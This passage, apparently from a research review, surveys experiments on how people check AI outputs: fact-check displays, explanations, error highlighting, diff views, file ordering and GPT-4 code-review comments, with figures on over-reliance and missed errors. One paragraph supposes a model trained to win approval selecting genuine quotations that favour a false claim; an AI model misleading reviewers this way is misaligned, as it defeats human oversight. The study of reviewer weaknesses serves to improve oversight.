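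Routing also limits how many errors people can catch. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. Nobody would review the other 125, so even perfect reviewers could raise overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### Ten displays of the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues then tested ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. They divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and eight saw different parts of the AI's work, from search results alone to a full record with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. The last group saw a one-turn debate, which consisted of two full records, without confidence scores, supporting opposite verdicts. Every group could research the sentences online, and the groups with AI help had read warnings that it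 could be misleading.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. (A chart caption in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the split results.)

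The quoted evidence helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. If we count disagreement with the AI's verdict as a flag, evidence raised d′ (how well people told wrong verdicts from right ones) from about 0.9 to 1.2, and raised c (their reluctance to flag) only from about 0.1 to 0.2. With reasoning and verdicts added, d′ was about 1.0 and c rose to 0.6, so people were much more willing to accept the AI's answer but hardly better than unassisted people at recognising when it was wrong.

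Adding a confidence score to the full record did not prevent over-reliance. People were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. A verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance, while the effect of a verdict alone was not statistically significant. Search results without selected quotations made no reliable difference, so the benefit seems to have come from picking out the relevant passages.

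The debate did not significantly help or hurt accuracy, which was 64.9% overall, slightly below the accuracy of people working alone. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and people may have ignored it.

The case for showing evidence alone is good but not overwhelming. It was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but that result would not be significant after a strict correction for testing nine displays. It also did significantly better than the debate and the verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other displays. Like every other form of help, it made people slower.

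Some crowdworkers could earn a bonus that doubled their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgements right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted accuracy from about 61% to 67%, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Higher pay had reduced over-reliance in the maze studies, where checking was quick. Extra motivation probably helps less when checking requires research.

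### What changed with practice

To collect enough votes on each sentence, Jain and colleagues let everyone who had taken part before use the evidence display. With it, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with this help reached 91.3% accuracy overall. This was significantly better than the 89.3% for routing with unassisted people, but the unassisted votes came from the first round, when people had less practice.

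A later round tested the displays again on more experienced crowdworkers. Routing then reached 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence, so practice may explain much of the earlier gain. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may make routing look somewhat better than it would on new sentences.

By this round, unassisted people were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a reliable difference. The full record with a confidence score significantly lowered accuracy, to 70.0%. Experienced people may have learned to find good evidence themselves, in which case the AI added little beyond its conclusions, which were sometimes wrong.

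These results come from crowdworkers checking single sentences, and a specialist reviewing a long report might use the AI's explanations differently. The main comparison covers only sentences on which the AI was unsure, so it provides little evidence about errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

The definition of over-reliance also matters. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was. An AI can draw the wrong conclusion from good sources. In such cases, the evidence-only display removes the wrong verdict and leaves the useful evidence, which may explain why it did no harm.

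Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person only 60%, an unsure person is sensible to follow the AI, even when it happens to be wrong. This is a fair defence of the reviewer, but a reviewer can follow the best available strategy and still catch almost none of the AI's remaining mistakes.

The AI's training gave it no incentive to mislead anyone. Its developers trained it on demonstrations by human fact-checkers, and an automatic check ensured that its quotations matched the web pages. A model trained to win approval could select genuine quotations that favour a false claim, and leaving out its reasoning would not protect reviewers from that selection.

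### Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty

An explanation can justify an AI's verdict or describe the AI's uncertainty. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds in an experiment that Sun's thesis reprints. Each of the 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims with an AI's verdict and certainty score, and the AI was right on four. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same page, and two of the three groups also saw a written explanation.

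One kind of explanation used the evidence to justify the verdict. The other described where passages agreed or conflicted and how this affected the AI's certainty. People then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research", which counts as a flag in the table.

| Written explanation | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 27% | 83% |
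| Of the verdict | 61% | 24% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 68% | 29% | 55% |

The three groups did not differ reliably in how often they followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and d′ was about 1.0 in each, so explaining the uncertainty had no clear advantage. Some participants understandably found these explanations contradictory. One explanation of a verdict with 31% certainty listed a phrase that raised the AI's certainty and two that lowered it, and readers had to work out what they meant together.

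Explaining the verdict did not cause the over-reliance seen in the DeepMind study. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied closely to the evidence make inconsistencies easier to notice. Participants could also reach the evidence more easily than they could a linked web page, and about 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. But every group saw the verdict and certainty score, so the experiment did not test evidence alone.

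The task may also have affected the result. In early trials, people had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. Someone who chose more research may have suspected an error or just been unsure, so these catch rates are not directly comparable with those from the other experiments.

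Evidence can also persuade people without good reason. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, but some participants trusted passages more when they contained statistics. Warren and colleagues also warn that an explanation built on selectively chosen evidence could be very persuasive, and that people might find the selection harder to notice in longer documents. The explanations in this experiment led fewer people to open all the evidence, and those who did not open the documents would be unable to tell if an explanation had left out an inconvenient passage.

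## Highlighting passages that may be wrong

Reviewers who do not read all the evidence have to choose which parts of an output to check. A confidence score for the whole answer does not help them choose, so some interfaces highlight the passages most likely to contain errors. A program called a detector scores how likely each word, phrase or image region is to be wrong, and the interface highlights everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off highlights more of the errors but also more correct text. Highlighting draws reviewers' attention to the highlighted parts and may draw it away from the rest.

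### How detectors choose what to mark

The simplest detector marks the words to which the model gave a low probability. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, show the weakness of this method in code written by Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. A new variable can have almost any name, so whichever name the model chooses has a low probability, and the detector marks it even though nothing is wrong. In one Python program, the detector marked "def", which was correct, but not "end", which Python does not use in that way. Such a detector also misses any falsehood to which the model gave a high probability.

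Developers can instead train a detector on errors that people have marked or corrected. It can learn to ignore harmless variable names, but it may miss errors unlike those in its training examples. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which trained tools for judging translations did poorly on unfamiliar subjects and on translations that were already good.

A fact-checking model compares each claim with a source. It can catch a falsehood that the first model generated with high confidence, but only if it finds the right source and the source is correct. None of these detectors can highlight an omission in the text, because there are no words to mark.

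### What happens to the unmarked errors

Here is an invented example of how marking passages can help or harm. A report contains 10 errors, and a reviewer finds 5 of them when no passages are marked. When some passages are marked, the reviewer finds 90% of the errors in those passages but only 30% of the others, because they pay less attention to the rest of the text.

| Errors marked, of 10 | Marked errors found | Unmarked errors found | Total found |
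|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

With only three errors marked, the reviewer does slightly worse than with no marks. Let u be the catch rate without marks, a the rate for marked errors and b the rate for unmarked ones. If all the errors are equally easy to find, marks help only when the share of errors marked is above

(u − b) / (a − b)

Here the break-even point is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. If the reviewer still found 40% of the unmarked errors, it would be one fifth. Even the detector that marks six errors makes the other four easier to miss, since the reviewer finds 1.2 of them instead of 2.

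For decades, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious regions. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews experiments in which such marks shifted people's attention. When Krupinski and colleagues circled regions of chest X-rays in 1993, readers got better at recognising tumours inside the circles but found fewer of those outside. Drew and colleagues tracked eye movements in a laboratory search task and found that marks narrowed the area people searched. Alberdi and colleagues found that readers missed twice as many targets when the software marked the wrong place as when it marked nothing.

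In a 2001 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, whether software marks helped radiologists depended on how accurate the software was. The radiologists did better with marks than without them when the software marked 90% of the targets and made one false mark for every two images. When it marked fewer targets or made more false marks, they did worse than with no marks, mainly because they missed more unmarked targets.

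Kneusel and Mozer tested graded marks, which show how confident the detector is, instead of boxes, which are either shown or not. In one experiment, 25 people had 15 seconds to find ten 2s among 100 handwritten digits, and digits more likely to be 2s appeared darker. Even with a weak detector (a d′ of 0.75), people had found 54% of the targets halfway through, compared with 49% without marks, and they did not fall behind later. In their experiments, graded marks also worked better than boxes. It is uncertain whether this carries over to text, since readers cannot spot a false statement by its shape.

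### Professional translators and planted errors

In the QE4PE experiment, Sarti and colleagues compared several detectors on professional work. Of the 42 translators who took part, 24 corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch, and the others prepared the human marks or judged the results. Each of the 24 worked with one of four displays, with three translators per display in each language.

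One display had no marks. Another based its marks on the translation model's uncertainty, measured by how much its word probabilities varied across ten runs with random parts of the model switched off. A third took its marks from XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had annotated. The last marked passages that at least two of three other translators had changed.

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, for example by removing a "no" from a medical finding and replacing the name of one enzyme with another. The last two columns of the table give the average number of major errors that professional judges found in a sample of each translator's finished work. The uncorrected translations had 55 in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

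| Source of the marks | Planted errors marked | Planted errors fixed | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | None | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Model uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Trained model | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Human consensus | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |

Translators given marked text fixed 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors than those given unmarked text. But even when every planted error was marked, they left 40% of the errors in place. Many must therefore have ignored a mark, or looked at the marked error and accepted it.

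The planted errors also allow a rough check on whether marks drew attention away from unmarked text. The trained model marked six of the errors in both languages. Translators who saw those marks fixed 78% of the six, compared with 61% for translators without marks. The model left three errors unmarked in both languages, and translators with marks fixed 36% of these, compared with 39% for translators without. The marks therefore seem to have helped where they appeared and done little harm elsewhere, but six translators and three errors are far too few to rule out a real loss.

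Sarti and colleagues found no notable difference in overall quality ratings between the displays. The counts of major errors varied widely, but not consistently across languages. In Italian, errors were fewest with human consensus marks, and both automatic detectors were associated with more errors than no marks. In Dutch, errors were most numerous with human consensus marks. Each group had three people, so much of this variation may be due to differences between individuals.

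Marks did not make translators consistently faster, and differences between individuals affected speed more than the display did. Two thirds of those with marks were slower on medical texts than when they later worked without marks, some taking twice as long. The same share were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check a marked medical term but can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post.

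The effect on editing depended on the language. Italian translators who saw the marks changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while Dutch translators who saw them changed about a third less. In both languages, translators who saw the marks changed marked text at least twice as often as unmarked text. This was partly because the marks were well placed, as translators who never saw them also changed those passages more often than the rest of the text.

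Human and automatic marks gave similar results on the planted errors (63% and 60%), so Sarti and colleagues suggest that more accurate detectors may not make marks much more useful. That is plausible for errors this blatant, but the Italian counts of major errors do not rule out a larger benefit from better marks. Most translators said the marks had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed, but the results for the planted errors suggest otherwise.

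### Marking code that people are likely to change

Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers each correct three short Python programs written by Codex, with ten minutes for each. One program had no marks, one had marks on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and one had marks on words programmers were likely to edit. The researchers identified likely edits by having other programmers correct the same programs and marking whatever at least four out of six changed. Both methods marked about the same amount of code across the three programs.

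The marks for likely edits worked better than the marks on improbable words. Programmers took an average of 8.6 minutes with marks for likely edits, 9.6 with marks on improbable words and 9.3 with no marks, although only the difference between the two kinds of marks was clearly significant. Their code passed 50% of the tests with marks for likely edits, 30% with marks on improbable words and 38% with no marks, but chance could explain those differences.

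Marking the words that were likely to be edited also led programmers to change more of them. They changed 65% of these words when they were marked and 47% when they were not. Marking improbable words had almost no effect, since programmers changed 26% of them with marks and 23% without.

The marks for likely edits do not appear to have made programmers neglect the rest of the code. Programmers with marks changed 13% of the unmarked words, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that programmers without marks also changed about 13% of the words that the detector would have left unmarked. Programmers without marks changed 21% of all words, but that figure includes the words most in need of correction.

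In one program, deleting the single marked character made the code pass every test, but it still failed in a rare case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw this mark submitted the flawed version, as did two of the eleven who saw no marks. Those three finished sooner on average (6.8 minutes, against 7.5). They may have stopped looking once they had fixed the marked character, but the groups are too small to be sure.

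This was close to a best case for the method, because people had already corrected the programs being tested. In ordinary use, a detector would have to predict edits from records of similar code. It would also tend not to highlight errors that most programmers overlook, because the records would contain few corrections of them.

### Marks that reassure

Some interfaces also mark text that is probably right. MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested both kinds of marks in a field experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Chakraborty, an Accenture executive, reports 140 participants in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024). They were all research professionals at Accenture and had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles from text produced by ChatGPT.

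One group saw orange marks on statements that might be untrue and, below the text, a blue list of details from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. A second group saw both of these, plus purple marks on text that matched the prompt and known sources. A third group saw no marks. The researchers used the marks as friction, a deliberate obstacle meant to make people slow down and think.

People without marks missed 31% more errors than the groups with marks in the first summary and 10% more in the second. They noticed 17% of the omissions, while people who saw only the warnings noticed 54% and those who also saw purple marks noticed 48%. Both groups with warnings still overlooked about half of the omissions, even though the warnings listed the missing details.

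On the first summary, the group with purple marks took 43% longer than the group without marks, and on the second it took 61% longer. The group that saw only warnings was not significantly slower. Marking the probably correct text therefore slowed people down and did not help them notice more omissions.

The researchers placed the marks partly by hand, so a real detector might do worse. They also left some planted errors unmarked, but the article reports no separate catch rate for these, which would have shown whether the marks drew attention away from other text. It reports no false-alarm rate either.

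All three groups agreed about equally that they had become more aware of which errors to look for. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that Gosline, one of the researchers, thinks this suggests overconfidence. It could also mean that people learned to follow the marks without getting better at spotting errors themselves.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, August 2025) reports two experiments in which 208 people compared ways of showing how well each part of an answer agreed with a source. People preferred the design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. They said it made the answer easier to check than plain text did, and they trusted the AI more with it.

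Nobody in these experiments had to find an error, so the ratings do not show whether colouring helps people catch more errors. In the first experiment, about half of the answer was wrong, and the researchers set the colours by hand. A real detector would sometimes colour a false phrase green, and readers who had come to trust the colours might then skip it.

A related experiment in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) did test people's judgement. A model used matching colours to highlight the facts in a question and the places where its answer used them. The highlights cut the average time people took to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and helped them recognise correct answers, but people also accepted wrong answers more often. Matching colours show that the model used a fact from the question, which can make the answer look well founded even if the reasoning is wrong.

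### Heat maps on X-rays

A heat map may colour areas where there is no injury. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested heat maps with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant judged three of 21 sets of arm or hand X-rays, first without AI help, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 sets.

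| Group and AI's diagnosis | Accuracy alone | After the heat map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Everyone, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, its feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. These drops combine the effects of the heat map and the diagnosis, and they were not among the differences Rainey and colleagues found statistically significant. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points, and the whole increase came after the AI showed its diagnosis.

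The clearest evidence against the heat map is that accuracy on X-rays showing an injury or disease fell significantly, from 65.9% to 57.6%, after people saw it. Accuracy then rose to 72.4% after they saw the diagnosis. The heat map may have drawn attention to the wrong place, although the experiment did not record where people looked. The two steps are not strictly comparable, because participants judged each image separately with the heat map but the whole set with the diagnosis. Many also viewed the X-rays on their phones.

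### How many false marks reviewers tolerate

None of the experiments described here establishes how many false marks it takes before reviewers ignore all marks. One programmer in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues remembered seeing an improbable word marked every two or three lines and said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it." The number of marks cannot fully explain this, because programmers did act on the marks for likely edits, which covered about as much code.

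Translators in QE4PE changed 20% to 37% of the marked text. The unchanged 63% to 80% overstates the share of false marks, since fixing a word may mean changing only a few of its letters. Some translators called the marks "more of an eye distraction" than a help, and others ignored them after noticing errors that the detector had missed. The groups with marks still fixed more of the planted errors than translators without them, so marks can be useful even when many are unnecessary.

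The most direct comparison is in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), where people corrected speech transcripts with no possible errors marked, a moderate number marked or many marked. Their corrections lowered the word error rate, a measure of how many words are wrong, by 0.47 with no marks, 0.48 with a moderate number and 0.45 with many. People rated the marks less accurate and less useful when there were many. Sixteen people preferred no marks, 18 preferred a moderate number and 4 preferred many.

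As models make fewer errors, a larger share of a detector's marks fall on correct sentences. Suppose a detector marks 60% of wrong sentences and 5% of correct ones. If 50 sentences in 1,000 are wrong, it marks 30 of them and about 48 correct sentences, so 39% of its marks are right. If only 10 are wrong, it marks 6 of them and about 50 correct sentences, so only 11% of its marks are right. Raising the detector's cut-off would remove some of the false marks, but it could then miss so many errors that reviewers would do better with no marks.

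## Diff views, file order and machine comments in code review

Programmers usually review a diff rather than a whole program. A diff shows the lines that a change adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. It directs attention much as highlighting does, but it marks every changed line, however unlikely the line is to be wrong, and omits most of the unchanged code.

### What a diff shows and hides

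The following invented change is meant to make an online shop show delivery times in hours instead of days. A minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one.

```
shipping.py
   def delivery_time(country):
-      return DAYS[country]
+      return DAYS[country] * 24

website.py
-  show(f"Arrives in {delivery_time(country)} days")
+  show(f"Arrives in {delivery_time(country) * 24} hours")
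```

The errors in this change are harder to see than a mistyped number would be. If the programmer had typed 42 instead of 24, a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing, because the number is in a marked line directly below the line it replaces.

Both files convert days to hours, so the website shows a customer that a three-day delivery will take 1,728 hours. Each new line looks right by itself. If ten other files came between these two, the reviewer would have to remember the first conversion when they reached the second.

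Suppose the shop also has a program that emails customers when a parcel is late. It still treats the delivery time as a number of days, so it now waits 72 days instead of three. The diff does not include this program because nobody changed it. The programmer also forgot to convert a separate function for express deliveries, and that omission does not appear in the diff either. To catch these two errors, a reviewer has to search the rest of the project for other code that uses the delivery time.

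In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, review one small and two larger code changes with planted errors. Some of the errors were "delocalized defects", which people can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. People with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, tended to find more of these. Working memory made almost no difference for other errors. This fits the idea that delocalized defects are hard to find partly because reviewers have to remember one piece of code while reading another.

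### Unified, side-by-side and structure-aware diffs

The example above is a unified diff, which puts old and new lines in one column. A side-by-side diff puts the old version on the left and the new one on the right. This makes it easier to compare a rewritten passage with the original, but each version gets only half the width of the screen.

An ordinary diff compares code as text, while a structure-aware diff works out the code's grammatical structure and compares that. If a programmer puts 50 existing lines inside a new condition and indents them, an ordinary diff may mark all 50 as changed, while a structure-aware diff can mark only the condition. It can also recognise that a function has moved, instead of showing a deletion and an unrelated addition.

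These reasons suggest that reviewers would need less effort, but they don't show that reviewers catch more errors. The experiments described below, on splitting changes and ordering files, did not vary the layout, so they cannot show which layout gives the highest catch rate. None of the three kinds of diff would reveal the late-parcel program, because they all start from the files that somebody changed.

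### Splitting mixed changes

Programmers often put unrelated work into one change, such as a new feature and a refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does. Splitting the two into separate changes should give the reviewer less to keep in mind. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this with 12 professional developers and 16 students in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*.

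Participants reviewed about 100 lines of changes across seven files of a Java arcade game. The changes gave one enemy new behaviour and moved some code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received the changes as one pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for review, and half received them split into two. The researchers planted three errors, so each group of 14 had 42 chances to find one.

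| Result | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| Problems reported that were not real | 6 | 1 |
| Suggestions for improvement | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Reviewers found slightly fewer errors with splitting, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the groups were too small to rule out a real benefit. Only one of the 28 participants found the third error.

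Reviewers of the split changes did report fewer problems that were not real (p = 0.03). This result is based on seven comments, and di Biase and colleagues tested several other outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. A false alarm can arise from what a diff leaves out. In one of the mistaken comments, the reviewer objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too.

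The evidence for keeping changes small is stronger. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found a larger share of the errors in small changes than in large ones. But splitting a change in the wrong place can hide an error. If the two files in the delivery example arrived as separate pull requests, perhaps with different reviewers, nobody might see both conversions together. Lines that depend on each other should therefore stay in the same change.

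### The file at the end of the list

Popular review tools, including GitHub, list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) summarises research in which more than half of reviews started with the first file shown, and almost 40% of reviewers' moves between files were to the next file in the list.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether file order affects which errors people find. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five short Java files as they normally would. The researchers had planted an error in each of two files and did not mention this to participants. For about half the participants, one faulty file came first and the other last, and for the rest the two swapped places. The researchers renamed the files so that the order always looked alphabetical.

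One error was an unchecked corner case. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to levels above 2. The other error was a missing "break", the instruction that ends one branch of a list of cases. Without it, the program calculated the shipping cost for the United Kingdom and then doubled it.

| Planted error | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
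|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner case were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 60% of reviewers find an error in the first file, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Reducing them by 64% gives odds of 0.54, a probability of 0.54 / 1.54, or about 35%. The catch rate in this example falls by about 25 percentage points, not 64.

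Reviewers also found the missing break less often when it was in the last file, but this effect was not statistically significant. With about 50 people in each group, the results are compatible with position having a similar effect on both errors.

Every participant had one of the two errors in the first file and the other in the last, so the results for both errors can be combined. Of the 50 participants who found exactly one error, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

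The first file was also on screen longer, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. Reviewers may have tired or decided that they had seen enough, as people do when they search for rare targets. When the researchers showed them the errors afterwards and asked whether the file's position had influenced what they found, about three quarters said it had not.

### Choosing a better order

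Some file must come last, so a new order helps only if it puts the files most likely to contain serious errors near the top. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) compared alphabetical order with putting the largest changes first, using 9,475 past reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, JetBrains' programming tool. They measured how near the top each order would have placed the files that reviewers commented on.

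Putting the largest changes first scored slightly better than alphabetical order, averaging 0.560 compared with 0.538. The score is 1 if the first commented file heads the list and 1/2 if it comes second. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the reviewers had worked from alphabetical lists and tended to comment more on files near the top. A comment also doesn't prove that there was an error, and a file with a missed error may have no comments.

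Many reviewers already choose their own order. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, found that in 44.6% of 23,241 pull requests, the reviewer went back at least once to comment on a file earlier in the alphabet. Some of these reviews started with the largest changes, and others with the files most similar to the pull request's description. Reviewers who departed from alphabetical order commented on a larger share of the files. They may have been more thorough to begin with, and people don't always comment on files in the order they read them.

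An experiment on reading tests (code that checks whether the rest of the program works) first shows that changing the file order can shift reviewers' attention without increasing it. Bouraffa and colleagues report that 93 developers carried out more than 150 reviews, and those who began with the tests found more of the errors in the tests and the same share of errors in the main code. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) adds that the tests-first reviewers found fewer maintainability problems, which make code harder to change later, in the main code.

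Baum and colleagues propose grouping related parts of a change together and, ideally, showing them on screen at the same time. This would put the two conversions in the delivery example next to each other. They tested their ordering rules in the experiment with 50 people, but the results were too uncertain to show whether the rules helped.

### Later bug fixes in 330,343 pull requests

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for signs of the position effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, each of which changed at least two files. (Their summary of the 2022 experiment says that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. That turns a fall in odds into a rise in probability and leaves out the result for the second error.)

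The researchers counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. They identified bug fixes by searching programmers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash". By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of files in position 30.

The difference is small and may not come from reviewers' attention. A file's position depends on its name and folder, so files late in the list may differ from earlier ones in what they do and how often they break. Later positions also contain a different mix of changes, because only large pull requests have a thirtieth file. To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to put the same files in different places, as Fregnan and colleagues did.

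The measure of missed bugs is also loose. A fix may repair something that was already wrong before the reviewed change, or that no reviewer could have noticed at the time. The researchers checked a sample of 384 descriptions by hand and confirmed that their keywords identified bug fixes well, but that check does not show that the previous review had missed a bug. More than half of the files met the definition, so it probably covers much more than reviewers' mistakes.

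Rahman and colleagues also found that each extra file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. At that rate, a file with a 30% chance of a comment would have about a 15% chance if the pull request had ten more files. Reviewers may spread their attention more thinly over large changes, but large changes may also contain more routine edits that need no comment.

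The odds of a comment were 17% higher for files that later needed a bug fix, so a comment did not mean that a file was safe. Reviewers may have recognised which files were risky without finding the bugs, or they may have commented on something else, such as style.

Reviewers missed bugs in more than 60% of the files in pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. That is plausible, but a few projects with unusual habits could also cause a dip that large at ten files, so the pattern is weak evidence against keeping changes small.

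### Reviewing code with GPT-4's comments

Many teams now have an AI model comment on a change before a person reviews it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such comments in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, using GPT-4, which is now long out of date. The 29 participants, nearly all professional developers, did 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted between one and seven problems, including logic errors, duplicated code and incorrect documentation.

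In a third of the reviews, developers started with no comments. In another third, they started with GPT-4's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. In the final third, they started with comments that described every planted problem. The researchers wrote these comments and had GPT-4 reword them, but told the developers that the comments were automatic.

Developers who started from GPT-4's comments kept an average of 89% of the problems it had raised, though the average counts (7.1 kept out of 8.8) suggest a share closer to 81%. Their finished reviews listed an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 in reviews written from scratch. But developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems either way, and starting from GPT-4's comments saved no time.

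The additional problems were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted problems averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4's additional ones. GPT-4 missed a serious error in one program, which used base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

Many of GPT-4's comments were valid, so keeping most of them is not in itself a sign of automation bias. Better evidence is how many problems the developers found that GPT-4 had missed. GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers kept all of those and finished with 50%, they found only 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points, or about 14% of what GPT-4 had missed, whereas developers working from scratch found half of all the problems. The 14% is rough because it combines an average with a median, and the problems GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for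 people to find.

The locations of developers' comments are consistent with this. Developers who started from scratch commented on a wide variety of lines, while those who started from GPT-4's comments mostly kept to the lines those comments covered. The benefit of GPT-4's comments was roughly offset by the loss of attention to other lines, as happens with highlighting when a detector marks too few of the errors.

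An existing comment does not always distract reviewers from the rest of the code. Spadini and colleagues gave 85 developers a change to review, either with or without a comment pointing out one bug. The comment did not make them miss other kinds of bug. When it pointed out a kind of bug that reviewers seldom look for, it helped them find another of the same kind. Unlike a single comment, a full review may distract reviewers from the rest of the code because it gives the impression that somebody has already checked everything.

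### Stronger AI reviewers

If a better AI reviewer found 80% of the problems and people behaved as they did with GPT-4, their finished reviews would include about 83%, compared with the 50% they found alone. They would still overlook about six out of seven of the problems the AI missed.

It is uncertain whether people behave the same way with stronger models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relied on the GPT-4 experiment for its account of how AI comments affect expert reviewers. It also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written pull requests.

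Recent models can catch nearly all the errors in some tests. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted about 1% of faulty programs, but they also rejected 16% of good programs when asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix. If 10 of every 100 programs are faulty, such a reviewer correctly rejects about 10 and wrongly rejects about 14. The person then mainly has to recognise the AI's false alarms, and the experiment with GPT-4 did not measure how well people do that.

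AI comments on everyday code may still focus on lesser problems. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI comments at Meta. Security accounted for 19.1% of the human comments and 2.0% of the AI ones, while best practices and standards accounted for 7.2% and 30.8%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the human sample included only comments that led to a change in the code, while the AI sample also included comments that programmers ignored.

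The timing of machine comments may matter. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing them only after reviewers have written their own review. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to see an AI's review at the start instead of having to ask for it, though this depended on how well they knew the code. Their preference does not show which arrangement helps reviewers catch more errors.

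### ARCTIC

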